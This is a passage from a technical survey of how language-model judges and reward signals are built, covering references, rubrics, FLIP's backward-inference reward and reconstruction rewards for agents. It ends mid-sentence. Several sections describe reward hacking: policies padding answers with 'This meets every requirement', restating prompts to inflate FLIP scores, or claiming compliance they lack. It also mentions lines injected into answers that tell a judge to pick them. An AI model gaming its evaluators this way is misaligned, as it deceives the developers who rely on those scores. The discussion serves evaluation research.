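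One explanation is that on these prompts GPT-4o knew little that a 70-billion-parameter judge did not. A better reference can still help a strong judge. When Shi and colleagues gave frontier models human-edited references, every model became more accurate on the pairs with an appealing wrong answer. The references also helped when the team used these judges to train models.

References raised the rate at which judges agreed with one another from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of that increase comes from higher accuracy, but judges given the same reference can also agree by repeating the same mistake from it.

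### Questions the judge cannot answer

An average over many prompts does not show where a reference matters most. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the questions a judge could answer from those it could not. They hired finance professionals to write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. One question is how a telephone lease with three payments should appear in a company's accounts. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and the experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as right or wrong.

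Five of the models then acted as judges. For pairwise judging, the researchers chose pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, on which guessing scores 0. GPT-4o's results were:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
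| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged responses well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. An expert's reference almost closed the gap between the two groups. Using its own answer as the reference made GPT-4o more accurate on the first group but less accurate on the second, where it compared the candidates with its own wrong answer. This may partly explain why self-written references added so little in the tests by Shi and colleagues, since gains on easy questions would offset losses on hard ones.

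The other judges followed a similar pattern. On questions it had got wrong, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored −0.08 without a reference, no better than chance, and 0.75 with an expert's reference. Qwen 2.5 7B with references matched GPT-4o without them on the questions each could answer, and did much better on the others (0.63 against 0.30). A cheap judge may therefore be enough for a developer who has good references.

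Judges can be less accurate with an incorrect reference than with none. Krumdick and colleagues added errors to some references and paired others with the wrong question. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with none. References from a different question gave 0.50, so the judges seem to have ignored them. References with an added error gave 0.21, because judges rejected correct answers that disagreed with them. In a few cases, a judge identified the error and overruled the reference.

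Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had such errors, either a wrong result or faulty reasoning. But developers don't have to write every reference by hand. GPT-4o answers that people had checked gave an agreement of 0.61, fairly close to the 0.69 for human-written references.

These questions have definite answers, and the experts marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The results therefore apply to the factual part of open-ended tasks, such as whether advice about medicines is safe, and much less to whether an essay is well argued. The judge models are also old. A current model could answer many of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong and would need fewer references for this test, but it would probably show the same weakness on questions at the limit of its knowledge.

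### Translation without a reference

Machine translation researchers have compared scoring with and without references for longer than anyone else, and they call the reference-free kind quality estimation. In a regular competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), metrics score the same translations and the organisers compare the scores with human ratings. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, by Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, reports that the winning metric in 2023, XCOMET, used references. Its reference-free version tied for second place, and BLEU ranked far below both.

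Translation is a favourable case for reference-free scoring. The source sentence contains everything that the translation should say, so a reference adds an example of good wording but few facts. A question about lease accounting gives a judge much less to check the answer against. The best translation metrics have also learned from large numbers of human ratings of earlier translations, and few other open-ended tasks have such data. The competition shows that a reference can add little when the prompt is informative and the scorer has good training data. This finding does not mean that metrics are free of the bias that Deutsch and colleagues described, which favours the outputs that the metric itself rates highest.

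### When a rubric helps a judge

Scale AI, the data company whose researchers developed Rubrics as Rewards, reports that a structured rubric lets a small judge approach the accuracy of a much larger one. But the improvement depends heavily on who writes the rubric and what they can see while writing it.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had a language model write the rubrics and then used them for judging. They used two tests. JudgeBench has difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and in the 350 pairs used here GPT-4o wrote both answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,000 human choices between chatbot answers. With GPT-4o as both rubric writer and judge, the accuracies were:

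| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 12 points on both tests, to below chance on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties may also contribute. If a checklist requires only a clear explanation and a final answer, two answers by the same model will often both pass every item and tie.

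The refinement method starts with eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model proposes criteria and splits a criterion into narrower ones whenever more than two of the samples meet it. It drops criteria that repeat others or that favour an answer by a weak model, Llama3-8B, over one by GPT-4o. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

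The last step sets the weights. Suppose each criterion votes for one of the two answers. Let $\mu$ be the list of the criteria's edges (how strongly each one's votes lean towards the right answer, with 0 for a coin flip), $w$ their weights and $\Sigma$ the covariance of their errors. Under some assumptions, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong answer satisfies

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

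A larger fraction means a lower limit on the error. If $m$ criteria have equal weights, edges and variances, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the fraction grows in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty criteria count as 20 independent ones if they are uncorrelated, but as only 1.9 if their correlation is 0.5. Seven criteria with that correlation already count as 1.75, so adding 13 more near-copies of "is well organised" would hardly help. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to pass and fail together, which raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

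The largest single jump on JudgeBench came earlier, when the rubric writer saw the sample answers. JudgeBench questions have right answers, and some of the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the judge. Some rubrics likely passed on facts from those samples and so worked as references. This is less of a concern on PPE, which records human preferences. There, the unrefined rubrics written with sample answers did worse than no rubric, and only the refined ones helped. Llama 3.1-405B showed the same pattern with smaller gains, from 57.4% to 64.8% on JudgeBench.

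*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested how much rubric quality matters. Each test pair contained a polished but worse answer and a plainer but better one. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, wrote five rubrics for each pair. GPT-5 then graded the rubrics, and the researchers kept 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric. Separately trained versions of the two models acted as judges.

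| Rubric | Tulu3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A random rubric made little difference on average, and in a separate measurement most self-written rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. Rubrics rated good or bad had much larger effects. But GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. This grading requires knowing which answer people chose, and a rubric that favored the right answer tended to count as good by definition. The experiment shows that judges follow rubrics, even bad ones, but not that anyone could identify the good rubrics for a new pair without knowing which answer people prefer.

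C2 is an attempt to do exactly that, using ordinary preference data for training. For each training pair, the researchers measured a rubric $r$ by the judge's margin with it,

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{better answer} \mid r) - \log p(\text{worse answer} \mid r)$$

Suppose the judge gives the better answer a probability of 60% without a rubric (a log-odds margin of 0.41). A rubric that raises this to 80% (a margin of 1.39) counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% (a margin of −0.85) counts as misleading. Kawabata and Sugawara trained a rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics, and trained the judge to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it starts again without one.

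Over four benchmarks, this raised the Tulu3 judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% and the Qwen3 judge's from 74.7% to 78.5%. Ordinary self-written rubrics had lowered the Tulu3 judge's accuracy to 52.8% and raised the Qwen3 judge's only to 75.6%. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 judge's accuracy to 70.4%. In C2 the rubric writer sees both answers, so a larger model's rubric may contain its own verdict, which the small judge can then copy.

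Rubrics written from the prompt alone are not always harmful. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics that separate hard rules from matters of degree. A judge of the same size then applies them, and can run short Python programs to check rules such as word limits, which language models often get wrong by reading. Together, the two models were more accurate on average than 8-billion-parameter rubric judges that compare answers in pairs, most clearly on following instructions. But Liu and Wang used human preferences to choose the training examples, keeping a rubric only if its scores agreed with the recorded choice, which happened for 73% of the pairs. Like C2, their method therefore relies on a lot of human judgement before scoring, though it needs none during scoring.

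### Expert writing that judges score lower

For tasks such as academic writing, a judge may know all the relevant facts and still prefer the worse text. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from well-regarded research papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. They then showed a judge the original and the replacement and asked which was better. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge. Depending on the combination, the judge preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer cannot explain this result.

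A standard rubric made this worse. GPT-5.6 used the rest of the paper to write criteria for each missing section, and the model's version scored higher than the expert's every time. The criteria usually listed everything in the paper that the section might mention. Models tend to restate the whole paper in each section, so they scored well, while the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

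The study assumes that the expert sections are better. If they are, these judges were right in only 15% to 37% of comparisons, which is far worse than guessing. A published introduction by a good researcher is usually better than a model's imitation, but it may not always be, and some readers might prefer the fuller version.

To fix this, the researchers learned the rubric from examples of expert writing. They started with a prompt asking a model to write criteria for a given paper. Another model then revised this prompt repeatedly to raise the expert sections' scores relative to the model's. It was told to look for real differences in quality, not superficial signs of AI writing. A first trial used 52 sections, from eight papers for training and five for checking. On the papers kept for checking, the average score of the expert sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and that of the model's sections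 fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of the change came from the lower scores for the model's sections. The new criteria reward sections that serve their specific purpose, include carefully chosen details and are brief.

The learned rubric needs no expert text to score a new section, but building it requires a lot of expert text. It is also optimised to rank human writing above a model's, so human writing scores higher partly by design. Success on the held-out papers shows that the criteria carry over to new texts. Researchers need readers' opinions to find out whether the criteria capture quality or only the difference between people's writing and that of current models.

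Meta's early human evaluation had only 38 judgements, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report from when Meta first presented the work in September. The researchers had trained a Qwen model against the learned rubrics. In 18 blind comparisons based on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the untrained model's 16 times. Readers of short stories preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. These margins are large, but they only compare the two models and do not show whether readers prefer the experts' originals. The 18 comparisons were also judged by people who had designed the method.

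On Wikipedia articles, the same training raised the Qwen model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human articles score 10. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Novaknown reports that Meta attributed the result partly to the limits of the judge used in training.

### Experts who agree only in part

The experts in the tests on finance questions could consult a correct answer, but research proposals have none, at least until someone has done the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

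The first scores were close to useless as a test, because held-out researchers agreed with a colleague's initial preference only 53% of the time. Keeping only the preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

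The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. A judge that guesses on 92 pairs will often score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other models, including later releases such as Opus 5, scored within that range. The order of the proposals affected the models' judgements. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this.

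A score of 77% would not be perfect judgement, and neither would 100%. As a rough guide, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers independently recognise it with the same probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

This gives $q \approx 0.87$. A judge that always chose the better proposal would match the labels only 87% of the time, and a judge that matches 60% of them would choose the better proposal about 64% of the time. If experts share mistaken preferences, their agreement overstates how often they are right, and the true $q$ is lower.

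A rubric did help here. Baig and colleagues gave the models the same written guidance on what to value that the human researchers had used. Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60%, Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, and Opus 5 from 46% to 51%. GPT-5.6 and the open model Kimi K3 gained a point or two. The test was small, so only the larger changes deserve much weight. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed results, because models often used them to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked.

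### Accuracy on answers that do not change

All of these tests use fixed answers, so they cannot show whether a judge stays accurate once a policy trains on its scores. A mistake that is rare in a benchmark can become common during training. Suppose a judge always prefers an answer that ends with "This meets every requirement". If that sentence appears in one pair out of 100, the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a policy trained on the judge's scores could learn to add the sentence to every answer.

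Liu and Wang trained policies with several rubric-based judges. Training with the most accurate of the judges that compare answers in pairs produced a policy that claimed to follow the instructions. That policy scored lower than the model it started from on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a model has followed instructions.

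## Experiments on inferring the prompt from the answer

Backward inference scores an answer by how well a model can guess the prompt from it. An answer that strays from the subject leads to a wrong guess and scores low.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang et al.) turns this idea into a reward called FLIP, which needs neither a reference answer nor a rubric. It targets small models, which take little compute to run but judge badly, partly because of the gap between writing and judging discussed earlier.

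### How FLIP computes a reward

The scoring model receives the answer, but not the prompt, and an instruction to infer the request that most plausibly led to it, including the user's intent, the required format and any constraints. It may not add details that the answer doesn't support. A program puts the real and the inferred prompt in lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and counts the words they share. Precision $P$ is the share of the guess's words that appear in the real prompt, and recall $R$ is the share of the real prompt's words that appear in the guess. The reward is their harmonic mean:

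$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the prompt is "Name the animal that symbolizes the U.S." and the policy answers "the panda". The scoring model might infer "Name the animal that symbolizes China". Without articles and punctuation, the two prompts have five words each and share four. Precision and recall are both 0.8, so the reward is also 0.8. (If the program kept the articles, the reward would be 10/13, or about 0.77.) The correct answer, "the bald eagle", gets 1.0 if the model guesses the exact question, so the wrong answer ranks lower but still gets a high score.

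The ranking also depends on how the model words its guess. From "the bald eagle" it might infer "Name the national bird of the United States". Not counting "the", that guess has six words, and only "name" appears in the real prompt, so the correct answer would score 2/11, or 0.18, which is lower than the panda's score.

We can derive the reward from an average over all the prompts that might have led to an answer. Let $x$ be the real prompt, $y$ the answer, $x'$ a guess and $s$ the similarity score. The expected similarity is

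$$r(x,y) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, y)\; \mathbb{E}[s \mid x, x', y]$$

Two independence assumptions simplify this. Given the answer, the guess does not depend on the real prompt, which holds because the scoring model never sees it. Given the two prompts, the similarity does not depend on the answer. This leaves

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid y)\; s(x, x')$$

No program can sum over every possible prompt, so FLIP uses one guess $\hat{x}$ and sets the reward to $s(x,\hat{x})$. This saves computation but adds noise. If a model gives one guess a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and their similarities to the real prompt are 0.8 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.6, but using only the more probable guess gives 0.8. The second assumption matters more, because it means that a fault in an answer affects the reward only if it changes the guess.

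In a chat, a reply such as "Yes, the second one" makes no sense without the earlier messages. The same formula works if the scoring model receives the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the earlier turns as context, and infers only the latest user message.

Counting words, as F1 does, was more accurate than the alternatives. With four Qwen3 models as scorers, F1 gave an average accuracy of 37.4% on the benchmark described below. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words, gave 36.1%. Asking the larger Qwen3-32B to rate the similarity gave 31.8%, and asking the scoring model itself gave 21.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that exact words matter because a poor answer often addresses a related request. For example, a request for three causes of the French Revolution is close in meaning to a request for an overview that stresses the causes,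 but an answer to one may be a bad answer to the other.

### Choosing the best of four answers

The main test used 1,313 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt and four answers, and the scorer succeeds if it ranks the best answer first, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The models averaged 34.5% with FLIP, compared with 17.3% as pointwise judges, 19.7% as pairwise judges and 21.0% as listwise judges.

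The paper's headline result is FLIP's average relative gain of 79.6% over judges that did worse than random guessing. FLIP's relative gain over random guessing is 38%, or 9.5 percentage points.

The judges fell below chance mainly because the test gives no credit when the top score is tied or the program cannot find a verdict in the output. For example, a pointwise judge that scores the four answers 8, 8, 7 and 5 gets no credit, even if one of the answers scored 8 is the best. Random choice never produces ties or unusable outputs. FLIP also produces some unusable outputs, but two F1 scores are less likely to be equal than two whole numbers from 1 to 10.

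Wang and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that a training pipeline gets no reward from an unreadable verdict. Many of the failures were also failures of judgement, in which the model declared a tie or wrote that it lacked the knowledge to decide. But developers can reduce formatting errors by other means, such as restricting what the judge may output, so it is useful to separate the two problems. The paper's appendix does this by repeating the comparison on valid responses only:

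| Method | Staying on topic | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, all outputs | 59.6% | 27.9% | 23.3% | 27.2% | 34.5% |
| FLIP, valid only | 61.3% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Listwise judge, valid only | 40.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| Pairwise judge, valid only | 35.5% | 29.7% | 28.9% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Pointwise judge, valid only | 26.6% | 23.3% | 19.5% | 37.0% | 26.6% |

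Counting only valid responses, FLIP's relative gain over the average judge shrinks to about 29%. Nearly all of its remaining lead over the listwise judge comes from spotting off-topic answers, where it is 20.5 points ahead. It leads by only 2.2 points on mathematics and 1.2 on factuality, and trails by half a point on precise instructions. The comparison still somewhat favors the ranking judges because they see several answers at once. They also fail to give a valid verdict more often than FLIP does, so their accuracy is probably measured on an easier set of items.

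FLIP is well suited to detecting off-topic answers because they often read like good answers to a different question. One prompt asks for reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. A rejected answer instead describes how American public opinion changed after the bombings, and from it the scoring model inferred a request for an overview of public opinion. The scores were still close, at 0.341 for the best answer and 0.318 for the rejected one.

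Factual mistakes sometimes change the guess as well. When asked to list 20 animated films from the 1990s, one answer included several from the 2000s. The scoring model inferred a request for films released between 1991 and 2005, and the answer scored 0.186, compared with 0.381 for a correct list. The method catches a mistake when it makes the answer fit a different question, but a wrong director's name would probably leave the guess unchanged.

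In another item, the user asked for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. FLIP scored the answer that complied 0.370 and one with a single emoji 0.174. From the first answer, the scoring model inferred that the user wanted "an emoji representation of politics". This inference was wrong but shared the word "emoji" with the prompt, so FLIP got this item right partly by luck.

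A preference reward model does much better than FLIP. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million comparisons, has a version built on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the models tested with FLIP. That version scores 79.5%, 58.0%, 40.0% and 71.6% on the four subsets, in the table's order, while FLIP with the same base model scores 65.7%, 28.4%, 24.6% and 26.3%. The public leaderboard gives partial credit for format failures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this cannot explain the 45-point gap in mathematics. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained reward model if one exists for the task, and FLIP if there is no preference data or the tasks keep changing.

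### Larger models

FLIP's advantage shrinks as models become better judges. With six models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP averaged 37.2%, against 33.9% for pairwise judging. FLIP still led on off-topic answers (70.3% against 47.3% for listwise judging, the best judging method there), but pairwise judging was better on factuality (32.9% against 27.9%) and mathematics (36.1% against 26.3%). Gemma 3 27B, for example, chose the best mathematical answer 59.2% of the time with pairwise judging and 25.7% with FLIP.

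Among the commercial models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% on off-topic answers with FLIP and 76% as a judge. GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% and 73.4%. Those models date from 2025. A developer who can afford to use a current leading model as a judge would probably gain little from FLIP alone.

Wang and colleagues tried combining the two approaches through a simple majority vote between FLIP and the three kinds of judge. Across the 13 small models, average accuracy fell from 34.5% to 20.4%. Three less reliable judges can easily outvote FLIP. They suggest that a future system could instead choose the method by task, using FLIP to check relevance and a judge to handle requests that the model should refuse.

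### Selecting answers and training on the reward

In best-of-N selection, FLIP chose among up to 16 answers to each prompt. The results below are averages over at most five small scoring models. The "word overlap" control scores an answer by its F1 with the prompt, without inferring a prompt from the answer.

| Benchmark | One answer | FLIP, best of 16 | Word overlap, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
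| IFEval (accuracy) | 54.0% | 62.5% | 52.3% |
| MATH (accuracy) | 23.7% | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| AlpacaEval (reward score) | 2.96 | 3.80 | 3.15 |
| Human Interest (reward score) | 29.99 | 31.51 | 24.71 |

Selecting answers by word overlap gave worse results than taking a single answer in three of the four cases, so FLIP's gains must come from the inference step. FLIP also beat the judges in this test. Pointwise rating came second, while the listwise and pairwise judges sometimes got worse as the number of answers grew.

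The training experiment used GRPO on about 12,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, taken from before its developers' final round of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained it with FLIP or a judge as the reward, using Qwen3 models of two sizes as scorers:

| Training reward | BBH | GPQA | IFEval | IFBench | Minerva Math | Average |
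|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 83.5 | 44.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| 1.7B judge | 85.5 | 42.9 | 78.0 | 19.5 | 91.8 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B FLIP | 85.8 | 43.1 | 81.3 | 20.5 | 92.3 | 64.6 |
| 4B judge | 86.1 | 44.6 | 78.2 | 19.6 | 91.8 | 64.1 |
| 4B FLIP | 86.3 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 20.1 | 93.0 | 64.9 |
| Developers' final training | 86.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 19.8 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

FLIP beat the judge by 1.1 points with the smaller scorer and 0.8 with the larger one. Most of the 1.1-point difference comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test. Both margins are small enough that repeating the training runs could change them. Training with the judge alone improved the policy by 1.2 points with the smaller scorer and 1.8 with the larger one, which is at least half of FLIP's gain in each case.

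FLIP was barely better than chance at choosing the best mathematical answer in RewardBench 2, but training with it raised the Minerva Math score by three to four points. Training with the judge produced almost the same improvement. Training on these prompts may have made the policy more careful or better at finishing its answers, even if the reward did not identify correct mathematics.

Although the training prompts were open-ended, all five benchmarks have answers that a program can check. This makes the results easy to measure, but they provide little evidence about essays or advice. AlpacaEval and Human Interest are closer to open-ended use, but their scores come from another automatic scorer rather than from readers.

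### Answers that restate the prompt

The obvious way to exploit FLIP is to repeat the prompt in the answer. The false answer "You asked which animal symbolizes the U.S. It is the panda" makes the question easy to recover, so it could outrank a correct answer that doesn't repeat the question.

Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a line of text to a randomly chosen rejected answer. Two versions were instructions to choose that answer or give it the highest score, which targeted judges. The third, a paraphrase of the prompt written by GPT-5-mini, targeted FLIP. FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size, but it had started well ahead, so it could lose accuracy and still come first. The added lines were also fixed in advance, whereas training a policy can produce many variations and reinforce those that raise its reward.

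The GRPO run gives better evidence on that point. It had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so nothing in the objective would have stopped the policy from learning to repeat prompts. Wang and colleagues counted repetitions in its answers to IFBench, a test of unusual instructions, before training and after 400 steps:

| Type of repetition | Before training | After training with FLIP |
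|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase | 34.3% | 35.3% |

In this run, the policy did not learn to restate the prompt in its answers, and the answers did not get noticeably longer. One reason may be that the scoring model bases its guess on the whole answer instead of copying a restated question. But 400 steps with one policy is a limited test, and a policy trained for longer might still learn to exploit the reward. Developers could remove copied prompts from answers before scoring, although paraphrases are harder to detect.

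### Qualities that do not affect the guess

An answer can identify its prompt perfectly and still be bad. Take the earlier warfarin question, worded as "Is ibuprofen all right for back pain if I take warfarin?" The safe answer warned that "those two drugs" raise the risk of a bleed, without naming them. The dangerous one began "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin". A scoring model might infer "Can I take these two painkillers together?" from the first and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" from the second. With these invented guesses, the safe answer would score 0.22 and the dangerous one 0.47. The dangerous answer scores higher because it names the drugs, which helps reconstruction more than correct medical advice does.

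FLIP would reward the policy for complying with requests it should refuse. If a user asks for instructions to make a weapon, a helpful reply makes the request easy to infer, while "I can't help with that" could answer thousands of prompts. Wang and colleagues left safety prompts out of their tests and propose inverting the reward for them, so that a close match between the inferred and actual prompts counts against the answer. A developer would then need a way to decide in advance which requests the model should refuse.

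Very short answers also carry too little information to identify the prompt, since "yes" or "8" could answer countless questions. Wang and colleagues found no case in their data where two different instructions plausibly led to the same answer, and they argue that exact matching is better for scoring one-word replies anyway. That is true when the right answer is known, but exact matching needs that answer as a reference. FLIP outperformed judges on short, medium and long answers, and its lead was largest on long ones, which give the scoring model more information.

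When the answer is in a different language from the prompt, the guessed prompt may also share almost no words with the original. Wang and colleagues recommend having a language model compare the two prompts in such cases, but model-based comparison was less accurate than F1 in their own tests.

### Earlier methods that work backwards

Before FLIP, *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting* (2022) used backward prediction to classify texts. To decide whether a film review is positive, an ordinary classifier computes the probability of the label "positive" given the review. A noisy-channel classifier computes the probability of the review given the label, which forces the model to account for every word of the review.

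Instruction backtranslation, introduced in 2023, creates training data by having a model read a good text written by a person and generate an instruction that the text could answer. Developers then train another model on the resulting pairs. The aim is to find a prompt for a text already known to be good, whereas FLIP starts with the prompt and uses a prompt inferred from the text to test the text's quality.

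Time Reversed Language Models (2024) is closer to FLIP. It trained a model from scratch on text in reverse order and used it to rank answers by the log-probability of the question given the answer. This measures how well an answer accounts for the exact question, without relying on a single guess at the question or on word overlap. But it requires a specially trained model and access to its probabilities, while FLIP works with any language model that can write text.

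### Hiding only part of the prompt

Translation suits reconstruction because translating an accurate German version of an English sentence back into English should give something close to the original. In most other tasks, the answer keeps less information about the prompt. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking for the total number of balls in a box with three red and five blue ones. Nobody could recover that question from the answer "8".

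Their solution is to reconstruct only one part of the input. They split the prompt into a known part $x_k$ and a hidden part $x_u$, and a model tries to recover the hidden part from the answer $y$ and the known part. If $\hat{x}_u$ is its guess and $d$ the distance between the guess and the truth, the reward satisfies

$$r(x,y) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda\, d(x_u, \hat{x}_u)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how severely the reward punishes errors. For the box, the model learns that there are three red balls and that the policy's total is eight, and must work out the number of blue ones. It gets five, which matches the prompt. Had the policy answered nine, the model would have got six and the reward would have been low.

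The reverse question must have a unique answer and be easy enough for the reconstructing model to solve. Otherwise the policy loses reward for that model's mistakes. In translation too, if "quick" becomes *schnell* in German and "fast" when translated back, the reward drops although the German translation was correct.

She and colleagues first posted this method in August 2025, about six months before FLIP. The method raised the score of Seed-X-7B, a translation model, from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, averaged over 756 pairs of source and target languages. On four mathematics competitions, it raised the average accuracy of four reasoning models by 6.4 points. In another experiment, training with this method and training on known answers to the same problems both reached about 35% accuracy after 600 steps.

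The choice of what to hide had a large effect. The average score of Qwen3-4B on three of the competitions rose from 77.2% to 84.7% with the step that selects suitable hidden parts, but only to 79.3% without it. Mathematics problems contain numbers that a program can hide and check, but a request for a wedding speech has no obvious equivalent. Translation was the only task in these experiments with many acceptable answers.

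He and colleagues classify DuPO as an external reward, separate from confidence and majority voting, because part of the original input serves as the ground truth. The policy cannot change the hidden number by becoming more confident, so their proof that the initial majority takes over does not apply directly. FLIP's prompt is also fixed. But He and colleagues did not train with either method, and a fixed target doesn't help much when it can also be recovered from many bad answers.

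### Reconstruction rewards for agents

Later work has applied the idea to agents, which take many steps to finish a task. In *Cycle-Consistent Search*, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to look up information with a search engine. A separate model tried to reconstruct the user's question from the search results and a version of the queries with names of people and places masked. They trained the searching models with GRPO, rewarding searches that led to a close reconstruction.

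With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave an average accuracy of 60.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks. Training on known answers gave 60.1%, and a judge with a rubric gave 58.0%. The team also varied what the reconstructing model could see:

| Visible to the reconstructing model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries, search results and final answer | 56.1% |
| Queries and search results | 54.5% |
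| Search results only | 58.4% |
| Masked queries and search results | 60.6% |

Leaving queries unmasked clearly hurt performance, because an agent can make its question easy to guess by typing it into the search engine. An and colleagues argue that the final answer also leaks the question, but with unmasked queries, including the answer raised accuracy by 1.6 points. No version combined masked queries with the final answer, so the effect of the answer alone is unclear. If the answer is hidden, the reward also cannot reflect whether the agent drew the right conclusion from what it found.

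The same team tested agents on open-ended research questions by having them write long reports, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded against detailed rubrics. Agents trained with the reconstruction reward scored about 8% to 10% higher, in relative terms, than agents trained with a rubric-based judge. They also scored 14% to 20% higher than agents trained on known answers, perhaps because that training used short factual questions. These results are more direct evidence on open-ended work than FLIP's training results, although they depend on one judge.

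*Iron* (Ying, Bu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to agents that operate websites and apps. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, infers from each one what the user would have wanted, and estimates the probability that this matches the real instruction. The most probable match guides the search for the next action. The method also trains on failed attempts by relabeling them. If an agent was supposed to book a flight but only found the timetable, the method relabels the attempt as a successful search for a timetable.

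Iron improved success on unfamiliar web tasks by a relative 25%, but this gain reflects the combined effect of the reward, the relabelled failures and an initial round of training on expert demonstrations. Both agent methods support the general idea of reconstruction, but neither repeats FLIP's tests on written answers.

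## Training experiments that keep or remove references and rubrics

A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy, so researchers also test references and rubrics in training. They start several runs from the same model with the same prompts and change only the reward. Another language model usually grades the results. If this grader has the same biases as one of the rewards, it will favour the policy trained on that reward.

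### Self-judging with and without a reference

Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote a reference answer to each instruction, for about $40 in total. The two models first learned to imitate these references. Each then wrote five new answers to every instruction and judged its own answers in pairs. The answers it rated best and worst for each instruction became a training pair.

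Training on the pairs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, it minimises

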